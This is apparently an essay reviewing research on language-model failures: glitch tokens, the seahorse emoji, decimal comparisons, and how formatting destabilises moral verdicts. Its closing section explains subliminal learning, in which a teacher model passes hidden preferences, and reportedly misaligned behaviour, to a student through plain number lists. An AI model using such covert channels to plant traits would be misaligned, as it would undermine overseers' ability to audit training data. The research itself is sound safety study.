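where *p* is the probability the network gave the token, and *y* is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never comes next, *y* is always 0 and the gradient is always positive, so every step of training pushes the score down. The network gets a great deal of practice at not writing the token and none at reading it.

A commenter on the *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* post used this difference to explain the results. GPT-3 has separate tables for reading and writing tokens. It handles a glitch token badly in the input, and it can't repeat the token because it has learned never to produce it. GPT-2 uses one table for both jobs, so training that keeps making the token less likely also moves its embedding. The commenter suspected that the clustering in GPT-2 came from how that model was trained and wouldn't hold for GPT-3.

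*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* offers a geometric explanation for why a model might be unable to write a token. Suppose the token's list of numbers, *w*, is a weighted average of the lists for other tokens:

*w* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …, where the weights are positive and add up to 1

A token's score is the product of its list and the final hidden state *h*, so this token's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the highest score, so it will always pick some other token. Being in such a position would therefore be enough to make a token unwritable, but the post presents the claim that glitch tokens are in one as a conjecture.

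### Is there a character behind "petertodd"?

*The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (April 2023) collects GPT-3's responses to the glitch token "petertodd", which spells a software developer's username. The post uses the name to refer to the token, not the person. The outputs were often dark, and the post warns readers about obscene and violent language. It offers little analysis, but argues that nobody can safely ignore the phenomenon because language models are becoming so important.

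Some readers thought "petertodd" revealed a character hidden inside the model, a figure of domination and decay that the model couldn't name directly. Another token, " Leilan", seemed to produce a benevolent counterpart. The outputs showed some pattern. When one user had a GPT-3 model express words as subtractions, it gave "petertodd" as "dictator" minus "president", and then "antagonist" minus "protagonist".

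Others replied that this reads too much into a technical accident. The network had learned almost nothing about the token, so its embedding ended up at an arbitrary point, possibly far from anything the network normally handles. On this account, the model's responses to "petertodd" are not evidence that the token means anything to it.

A comparison with GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary, supports the reply. The user who tried the subtractions found that GPT-J didn't have the same associations, and the tokens nearest to "petertodd" in its embeddings were innocuous. If language models absorbed the character from human culture, it should turn up in more than one of them. This was only an informal check, though, and GPT-J is much smaller than the largest GPT-3 models.

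"Arbitrary" may also be slightly too strong, since even a few training examples can affect how a model treats a token. ChatGPT sometimes interpreted the r/counting usernames as numbers, which makes sense because those names appeared beside numbers. Another reader noticed that "petertodd" tends to appear online near long cryptographic codes, which are almost impossible to predict, and suggested that the network had learned to associate the token with disorder.

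The dark outputs are unsettling, but even if they had a consistent theme, they wouldn't require concepts unlike ours. Dictators and villains are stock figures in human writing. A network given an unreadable name still has to continue the text, and GPT-3 did so with characters that people invented.

### Glitch tokens in newer models, and how to repair them

Some models newer than GPT-3 also have glitch tokens. Willison (2025) drew attention to tests of DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two Chinese models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", the models sometimes treated it as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

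*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples of errors from a later version of DeepSeek-V3. The model gave the length of "Kapunoang" as three. Asked to spell "ispiele", it answered "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". Because "ispiele" is the end of *Beispiele*, the German word for "examples", the model seems to have represented the fragment's rough meaning while getting almost all of its letters wrong. A single example can't prove much, but this is the kind of error we would expect if the peripheral view is right.

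To find glitch tokens systematically, Fan and colleagues asked each model to repeat every usable token in its vocabulary. Llama 2 7B failed on 4,743 of 31,771 tokens, or about 15%. Any failure to repeat a token exactly counted, so some of those tokens may have had plenty of training and failed for another reason.

The researchers then compared the network's internal activity for glitch tokens and normal ones. The difference grew in the later layers, especially in the steps that process each token position separately. An error that starts at the input can therefore grow in later layers instead of being corrected early.

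Their repair adds a small correction to some of the later layers. Each affected table of weights, *W*, becomes

*W* + λ(α ÷ *r*)*AB*

Here *A* and *B* are narrow tables that training adjusts while *W* stays fixed, and *r* is the width they share. The researchers set both *r* and α to 4. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *A* and *B* together have 32,768 numbers, while *W* has nearly 16.8 million. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise.

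After training on glitch tokens paired with correct answers, the method repaired 86.88% of them on average, compared with 50.08% for the previous method, which adjusted abnormal activity directly. This success suggests that enough information about a glitch token reaches the later layers for the network to identify it, even though the network normally fails to do so.

The repair leaves ordinary performance intact because the switch keeps the model exactly as it was when the input contains no glitch token. Intact performance therefore doesn't show that glitch tokens and normal concepts are naturally separate inside the network. The training also taught the model answers about particular strings, so a repaired model may be able to repeat a word without having learned what it means.

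Glitch tokens are still the best example of an input-level fault. They have a general explanation, the problem is limited to certain vocabulary entries, and the same letters can work normally when the model receives them as more familiar tokens, as in Long's "riedenheit" example.

### The seahorse emoji

Errors can also arise at the output end of the network. Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users noticed that several chatbots claimed there was one. When asked to show it, a chatbot would print a fish or horse emoji, say that this was wrong and try again, sometimes many times in a row.

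Theia Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, converted the hidden state at each layer of a Llama model into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. Partway through the network, the highest-scoring tokens suggested a seahorse together with the beginning of an emoji. The model seemed to be building "seahorse emoji" much as it would any real emoji. But the vocabulary contained no seahorse emoji, so the final step produced a similar one, such as a fish or a horse.

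If this explanation is right, the model has a sound concept of a seahorse but can't express it as an emoji. Its repeated corrections support this. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can read it and recognize that it isn't a seahorse, which requires some idea of what a seahorse looks like.

The missing output doesn't explain why the model thought the emoji existed. Many people have the same false memory, so the model may have learned it from their writing or made the same reasonable guess, given how many other sea animals have emoji. Either way, the false belief is quite human. Continuing after failed attempts is less human, though a person who could see a character only after typing it might also try more than once.

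Converting early hidden states into words is imprecise, because the model isn't yet preparing to write the next token at those layers. The explanation also rests mainly on one analysis. A good test would be to add a seahorse emoji token to the model, with a suitable entry in the output table but no other training. If the model used it immediately, the missing output would be the cause.

### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.9

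Many models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer typically splits the numbers at the decimal point, so the network receives 11 and 9 as separate tokens and compares them as whole numbers.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a different cause in *Monitor* (2024), which introduced a tool for looking inside language models. The researchers took a Llama model that said 9.11 is larger than 9.8 and looked for the internal units that contributed most to the wrong answer. Some of these units normally respond to dates, including that of the September 11 attacks, and others to Bible verses. When the researchers switched off these units, the model gave the correct answer.

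The error makes sense in those contexts because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, September 11 comes after September 8, and software version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. If this analysis is right, the model has several ordinary human ways of reading "9.11", and the wrong ones influence its answer to a question about decimals. Millière and Rathkopf would call this interference from another process, but it occurs among the model's concepts rather than where the system takes in or outputs text.

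This evidence calls for caution, partly because researchers label a unit by the texts that activate it most, and the same unit may have other functions. Switching off units can also correct an answer by disturbing the network in some unrelated way, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of switching off equally active units unrelated to dates or verses. Tokenization may still contribute, since the network can receive a date and a decimal as the same tokens.

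Adding units of measurement would help show whether models misjudge 9.11 and 9.9 because of tokenization or because the numbers can also be read as dates or Bible verses. "Is 9.11 metres longer than 9.9 metres?" keeps the same digits and tokens but makes those other meanings irrelevant. Competing meanings would be the better explanation if the mistake became much rarer, and tokenization would be the more likely cause if it stayed as common. Comparing 9.11 with 9.90 would be less useful, because 9.90 is larger as a decimal and also comes later as a verse or software version.

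### How to tell an edge fault from a deeper one

The same test works for all four failures. Researchers should change only the suspected faulty part, keep the meaning of the question the same, and see whether the error goes away. They should then check whether other tasks that depend on that part also improve, because a true repair of the input or output should help with all of them. If the error remains, or the model improves only on the question it practised, the cause lies in how the network processes its input.

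| Failure | Tokenizer explanation | Key evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted letters | Tokens hide the letters | Separate letters don't reliably help, but reasoning first does (Xu and Ma) | Partly an input fault, partly a failure to use a counting procedure |
| Glitch tokens | The vocabulary contains tokens the network hardly met in training | A small correction repairs 86.88% of them (Fan and colleagues) | Input fault that can grow in later layers |
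| Seahorse emoji | The vocabulary has no way to write the emoji | The middle layers seem to represent a seahorse and an emoji (Vogel) | Probably an output fault, combined with a false belief that people share |
| 9.11 judged larger than 9.9 | The network compares 11 with 9 | Switching off units for dates and Bible verses corrects the answer (Transluce) | Probably interference between familiar concepts |

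## Whether formatting changes a model's moral judgments

Researchers can check a model's answers about letter counts and decimals against correct ones, but moral questions often have no correct answer, so researchers mainly measure whether the model's verdicts are stable. On the peripheral view, changing a question's layout should rarely change the verdict.

### An earlier dispute about factual questions

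Researchers first studied the effects of layout on tasks with known answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a program that generated equivalent layouts of the same prompt. The program could capitalize headings such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", replace the colons, change the spacing between the two parts, or number a list with Roman numerals instead of letters.

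"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" compared models' best and worst accuracy across ten prompt layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions still had large gaps. However, the layouts that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, which would be surprising if the models shared a strange way of reading.

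In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues had mostly looked at the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers and counted the model right if the correct answer ranked highest. But a model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give very little probability to "B" as its first token. The ranking of A, B, C and D as first tokens is then weak evidence of the answer it would have given.

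Hua and colleagues let the models write their answers and had another model judge whether each one matched the correct answer. Across 12 versions of the instructions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

That is a strong reply about average accuracy, but individual answers were less steady. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 versions or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can hold steady if about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they wronged a friend gets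 a single answer, which might have been different under another version of the prompt.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

The largest test of moral verdicts uses posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers can blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had four models judge them. The models gave 35,268 verdicts on the original posts and 129,156 on edited versions.

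Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the edits, which were of three kinds:

- Surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Point-of-view edits removed the references to Reddit and retold the story either in the first person, ending with "Am I at fault?", or in the third person, about "the main person".
- Persuasion edits added a sentence that favoured one side, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

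Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

The researchers also varied the protocol, meaning how they asked for the verdict. Normally the model received the instructions and the post together and gave its verdict before its explanation. In one variation, it explained first. In another, the researchers moved the instructions to the system message, the part of the input where a developer usually tells a chatbot how to behave. In the last, the model received only the post, with no instructions.

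The table shows how often each change led to a different verdict. The second column is the share of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model didn't all agree.

| Model | Three runs disagreed | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
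| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Are the surface flips only noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. They conclude that this is largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency, since verdicts varied across three runs on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts.

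But the two figures measure different things. A flip means that one verdict on an edited post differed from the model's usual verdict on the original. The inconsistency figure counts a post if any of three runs differed. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, a single new run will differ from that verdict 5% of the time, but at least one of three runs will differ about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), so the inconsistency figure would be nearly three times the model's real rate of random flips.

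This explains how DeepSeek's judgments could seem to change more often on identical posts (13.4%) than on edited ones (8.2%). It also means that the surface edits probably caused some of the flips. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the flip rate on edited posts exceeds even the inflated rate on identical ones.

Even so, the effect is small, and some of the edits may not have been trivial. One edit to a post about body image removed the narrator's height, age and weight, details a human reader might consider relevant. None of the surface edits deliberately changed spelling, spacing or line breaks, so they test whether a model ignores unimportant content rather than unimportant form.

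### Why retelling a story changes the verdict

Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than random variation can explain. Third-person versions flipped 27.3% and first-person versions 21.3%. The edits made the models less likely to blame one person and more likely to blame everyone or no one.

The first-person result is surprising because the original posts were already in the first person. In one case that changed the verdict of at least three models, the example given of the edit is a change from "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" "AITA" is the Reddit community's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole?", which differs slightly in meaning, since a person can be at fault for a careless remark without being an asshole. The Reddit wording may also lead a model to predict what that community would say, while the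 neutral wording asks for a more general opinion.

The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, so the 24.3% combines the effects of narrative perspective, the missing Reddit context and different instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are. A person might also judge a stranger's story differently from a confession.

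Persuasion edits, which flipped 10.8% of verdicts, give a clearer example of a model drawing an inference. In one post, a man described questioning his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine had often made her very anxious. Three of the four models initially said nobody was at fault. After the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

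The edit was meant to help the narrator, but across all the posts, claims of innocence increased the share of verdicts against him by 1.9 percentage points, so the models weren't simply agreeing with him. Many people would also become suspicious of someone who ended his account of a disagreement by declaring himself blameless. But the edit didn't change what he had done, and it is debatable whether his tone should settle who was at fault.

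### Changing how the question is asked

The protocol changes are closer to the layout quirks that are hard to explain on the peripheral view. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though the wording of the story stayed the same. Yet GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model on repeated runs, giving the same verdict three times on 96.1% of posts. Consistency over repeated runs is therefore weak evidence of a settled judgment, because a model can reliably repeat a verdict under one protocol and still give a different one under another.

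The 39% comes from only 100 unedited posts, so sampling error alone could put the true rate roughly ten points higher or lower. The comparison also doesn't isolate the position of the instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the two sets of instructions as identical, but the versions they print differ slightly. For example, the system version has shorter definitions of the verdicts. Developers also train models to give the system message special weight, so moving a request there is a meaningful change, unlike adding an extra space.

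Over a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, structured protocols (those that asked the model to choose from the fixed verdicts) agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two judges who mostly blame the other person will often match without reading the posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers report a kappa of 0.55, which makes it possible to work out the chance agreement:

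*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) ÷ (1 − κ) = (0.676 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.28

Two protocols with unrelated verdicts would therefore have matched on about 28% of the posts. The real protocols matched on about 40 percentage points more, which is 55% of the possible 72-point improvement over chance. Two different models judging the same post agreed 70.8% of the time on average. Changing the protocol thus seems to affect a model's verdicts about as much as replacing the model with another company's, although the two agreement rates come from different samples.

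More dramatically, only 35.7% of the verdicts matched across "all three protocols". That group almost certainly includes the protocol without instructions, because the researchers report similar rates of change for what they call the three alternative protocols. On unedited posts, 64.8% of the verdicts matched across only the three structured protocols.

The results without instructions need particular caution. The models often replied with sympathy and practical advice, so another model had to decide which verdict each reply implied. On a test set weighted towards ambiguous replies, that model agreed with one human annotator only 47.5% of the time and with the other only 55.9%. The annotators agreed with each other on about two-thirds of the replies. Some of the 55% flip rate in the last column must therefore come from misclassified replies. The classification was much more reliable on the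 simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

A model may also answer differently because it was given a different task. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, and in 9.2% when given no instructions. Similarly, a friend who thinks you behaved badly in a quarrel might offer advice when you describe it, and tell you that you were wrong only if you ask. The difference in the models' answers therefore doesn't prove that their assessment of the quarrel had changed.

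### Which verdicts are fragile

Verdicts that blamed only the other person were by far the most stable, with 8.9% changing after content edits. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable, though the researchers give two different rates for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. In all four models, a verdict was more likely to change after an edit if repeated runs on the same post had produced mixed verdicts.

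The choice of posts affects the claim that protocol matters more than content. For the protocol experiment, the researchers chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's answers, so half were posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other person. Verdicts on the selected posts flip much more easily, so the experiment's flip rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits or the 24.3% for point of view. Protocol changes would probably flip fewer verdicts on a normal selection of posts.

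The selection also makes the direction of the flips harder to interpret. When a protocol change reversed whether the model blamed the narrator, it cleared the narrator 1,715 times and implicated them 395 times. The ratio is still about three to one (940 to 295) when the protocol without instructions is excluded. Content edits more often turned the verdict against the narrator, with 5,426 reversals against them and 3,283 in their favour. But most narrators in the full collection started out cleared and could only move towards blame, while the protocol sample contained many more who started out blamed. The pattern isn't random, but the starting verdicts probably explain part of it.

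Reasoning before answering almost eliminated letter-counting errors in GPT-4o, but it doesn't eliminate instability in moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on the same 1,200 posts, and the models' verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time. Posts where the models rechecked their reasoning under every protocol received the same verdict across protocols 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for posts where they never rechecked it. Rechecking may not have caused the instability, since a difficult post is likely to produce both.

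The models' verdicts were less stable after the point-of-view edits, but their explanations contained no warning of this, and the language was very slightly more confident. As with letter counting, the models seemed poor at recognizing when their answers were unreliable.

### Typos and extra spaces in medical messages

The Reddit study leaves out the simplest input-level quirks, errors in spelling and spacing. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested these on messages from patients. A simple program made some of the edits, adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or putting everything in capitals or lower case. A language model made the others, changing the patient's gender or making the message sound more anxious or dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, then gave recommendations, which the researchers sorted by whether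 the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a test or referral.

The table shows the average change in these recommendations, in percentage points.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Medical recommendations involve weighing risks and deciding who should get care, though they aren't moral verdicts. Typos and spaces affected the models' recommendations even though they left the medical facts intact. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and the models are now old. Dramatic language had about twice the effect of typos on advice to stay at home, just as retelling a Reddit story had more effect than trimming it.

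After the program added spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The spaces didn't change the meaning of the text, and the patient's gender should have been irrelevant, but the two interacted. Averaging over all patients would have hidden this effect. Safety training also sometimes fails when a request is written in an unusual way.

The spelling results are easier to reconcile with the peripheral view than the protocol results are. If the network failed to rebuild some of the misspelled words, the model was basing its advice on a slightly garbled message. Researchers could test this by asking the model to correct the typos before advising the patient. If its recommendations returned to normal, the problem was in how it read the message.

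### Do models rank moral values?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked the more basic question of whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral values, as they should if the model weighs those values against each other. Such a ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

They illustrate this with a model that has to choose among three military targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting the second would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting the third would destroy a religious site. If the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no ranking can account for its choices, even though it might give a sensible reason for each one.

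The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok and Gemini, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. There were six sets, arranged by severity, and each model saw every set with the two options in both orders. The researchers took the probability of each answer from the model's first token.

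Probabilities need a looser definition of a ranking, and the researchers used three:

- The weak test requires one ranking that the model follows at least half the time for every pair. The models passed on 36 of 60 sets.
- The strict test raises that to nine times out of ten. They passed on 8 of 60.
- The mixed test allows the model to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive. They passed on 13 of 60.

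The weak test is hard to pass by luck. Seven violations make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ ways to choose the worse member of each pair, or about 2.1 million. Only 5,040 of those (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random would pass about one time in 416. A 60% pass rate therefore shows that the choices had a good deal of structure.

The structure was sensitive to presentation, though. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed in three of its six sets. Some of these changes may have been minor, because two neighbouring values trading places counts as a different ranking, but others were larger. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad after the swap.

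When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had put the same two violations at the top and bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this an "aggregation artifact" and argue that averaging created the appearance of a stable hierarchy.

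Averaging may be less misleading than that suggests. Suppose a model considers physical harm somewhat worse than disloyalty but also tends to choose whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders would cancel that tendency and reveal the preference. Averaging over different sets of violations is harder to justify, because their severity varies and a sensible judge might rank them differently. The published averages combine both orders and different sets, so we can't tell from them whether a position bias hid a real preference.

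The models also had to answer before doing any reasoning. A model that could compare the two violations step by step might reach more consistent conclusions.

### People change their verdicts too

Wasson and colleagues note that human moral choices also reverse when researchers change the order or framing of the options. If people do this too, a model's reversals are not evidence of an alien way of thinking. Researchers should therefore judge a model's consistency against that of people rather than against a perfect standard.

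In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models with people on dilemmas where someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm. They added context known from psychology to affect human judgment. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. To reduce the effects of format, they averaged each model's answers over three ways of asking and both orders of the options.

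Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. People did too, but for partly different reasons. Family ties had the largest effect on them, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. The survey had only 132 participants and 20 dilemmas, so the order of the human effects is uncertain. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to context as they did.

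Sauter and Schirmer also cite a finding by Cheung and others that language models amplify cognitive biases. If models exaggerate human biases, they differ from people in degree. That is a much weaker claim than saying they have different moral concepts.

The best direct comparison between people and models comes from medicine. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models judge the same cases, including versions that changed the patient's gender or tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful.

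A change of tone might convey medical information, so the researchers looked separately at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. In those cases, the models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 points (Google's MedGemma) and 14.2 points (a version of DeepSeek R1), while the physicians' rose by 0.8. This suggests that models reacted to changes that experts considered unimportant. But selecting cases where physicians were consistent makes physicians look better, just as selecting cases where a particular model was consistent would make that model look better. The comparison shows that the models' instability extends beyond the cases where physicians changed their minds, but it exaggerates the gap between models and physicians.

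### Three ways to read a flip

When a formatting change flips a model's moral verdict, the flip could be noise, a reasonable inference from context, or a sign that the model had no settled judgment. Each explanation fits some of the evidence.

Noise accounts for many of the verdicts that changed after surface edits, especially on posts where a model already gave mixed verdicts. But it can't explain why GPT-4.1, which hardly varied on repeated runs, changed so many verdicts when the instructions were moved.

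Some flips look like reasonable inferences. A narrator who insists on his innocence gives readers some reason for doubt, and "Am I at fault?" isn't the same question as "Am I the asshole?" On this reading, the model has understood a difference in meaning that the researchers tried to remove. This reading is less convincing when the model gives its reasons before its verdict, and it fails when the change is adding extra spaces or swapping the order of two options, because those changes carry no information about what anyone did.

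The most plausible explanation for these cases is that the model has no settled judgment. It still has moral knowledge, since its verdicts are fairly stable when one person is clearly to blame and its choices between values are far from random. But in a close case, the model may be about equally likely to give any of several verdicts, and details of the prompt can determine which one it gives. People have unsettled opinions too, but a thoughtful person might say that a case could go either way. The models under the structured protocols almost always chose a verdict.

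These unsettled verdicts count against the peripheral view, but they give the alien-cognition view only limited support. That view predicts consistent shifts, even in easy cases. The flips found so far are mostly in difficult cases, and their direction depends partly on how the researchers chose the posts.

### Asking people and models the same question twice

A fair comparison would measure people and models in the same way. Researchers would take a few hundred dilemmas, without first selecting those on which either group is stable, and ask each person about the same dilemma twice, several weeks apart. Half the time, the text would be identical. The other half, it would differ only in spelling, spacing, line breaks or the order of the answers. The effect of form would then be

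share of verdicts that change when the form changes − share that change when the text is identical

Models would answer the same pairs in separate conversations, with the same instructions and list of verdicts. Subtracting the second share would remove ordinary inconsistency from both groups. The Reddit study's comparison with three repeated runs didn't do this properly. A separate set of retold stories would show whether people and models draw the same inferences from a change in perspective.

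If formatting affected models' moral judgments no more than people's, the peripheral view's prediction would hold as well as we could reasonably expect. If it affected models more, but only on dilemmas that also divide people, the models would probably lack settled judgment in hard cases. The alien-cognition view would gain real support if a change of layout led several models to excuse the same acts, ones that nearly everyone condemns.

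## Whether training on surface patterns can change a model's values

The experiments on moral verdicts varied the input to a finished model, but developers also train finished models further, which changes the network itself. If the peripheral view is right, further training on patterns without moral content should leave a model's values unchanged. Since 2025, several experiments have cast doubt on this prediction, including one that used lists of random-looking numbers.

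### Preferences that travel through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. The following year, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. It has four steps:

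1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and collect 30,000 replies.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, then keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those lists and ask for its favourite animal.

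The student never receives the instruction about pandas. For comparison, a second student trains on lists from a copy of the model without that instruction.

The largest reported change came when the researchers tested politicians instead of animals. A Qwen student model trained on neutral lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on lists from a teacher model with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%.

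Other results were much weaker, and some were reversed. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on number lists from teachers that favored those animals. Google's Gemma changed less than Qwen, and a Mistral model hardly changed at all. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers did.

A person would find nothing about pandas in the lists, and a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's lists from the neutral teacher's. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result resembles that of the classifiers that learned to recognize cats from pictures in which people saw no cats.

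The comparison students also trained on thousands of number lists, but they didn't acquire the preferences. So the lists pass on the preferences only because a model with those preferences wrote them, and the lists must carry some trace of them.

Cloud and colleagues also reported that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student, but van der Weijden and colleagues tested only preferences, such as liking pandas, which are far from values. They couldn't repeat the main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the company no longer offers the training service. Their closest result to a change in conduct was that Qwen refused fewer questions about its favourite politician after the training, down from its normal 20% to 25%.

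### Two tokens that rise together

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an explanation based on tokens in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Each token's score comes from multiplying the final hidden state by the token's row in the output table, so if two rows point in similar directions, whatever raises one token's score tends to raise the other's. They call such tokens entangled, and their standard example is "owl" and "087".

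A small example shows how this could carry a preference. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the output table had three rows.

| Token | Row | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 087 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 412 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

An instruction to love owls moves the teacher's hidden state from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The teacher has to write a number, so it can't write "owl", but "087" is now about 3.3 (*e*^1.2) times as likely as "412".

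The student starts at (0, 0) and trains on lists in which "087" is unusually common. Training moves its hidden state towards the row for "087" and away from the row for "412", in the direction

(0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2)

One full step that way raises the score of "owl" by 0.6, although the student has never seen the word. If the rows for "087" and "owl" had been at right angles, the score would have stayed at zero. The example assumes that a shift learned while continuing number lists persists when someone asks about animals, and this assumption is what most needs explaining.

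*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the geometry by setting the overlap by hand. The trait was a favourite digit, whose nearest neighbours in the output table were nearly all other numbers. A row with no overlap gave exactly zero leakage, and greater overlap generally gave a larger rise in score (a rank correlation of 0.73 over 27 rows). However, leakage between two numbers is less surprising than leakage between a number and the word "owl".

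Zur and colleagues got a similar effect without training. They told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, and the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for training on number lists. They also found that the numbers entangled with an animal usually appeared more often in lists from teacher models that favoured it. A classifier given one list at a time could miss a small excess of this kind, even if it showed up across the whole collection.

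### Evidence that entangled tokens are not the main cause

Zur and colleagues removed the numbers that the teacher was unlikely to write, because these include most of the entangled tokens. This cut the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

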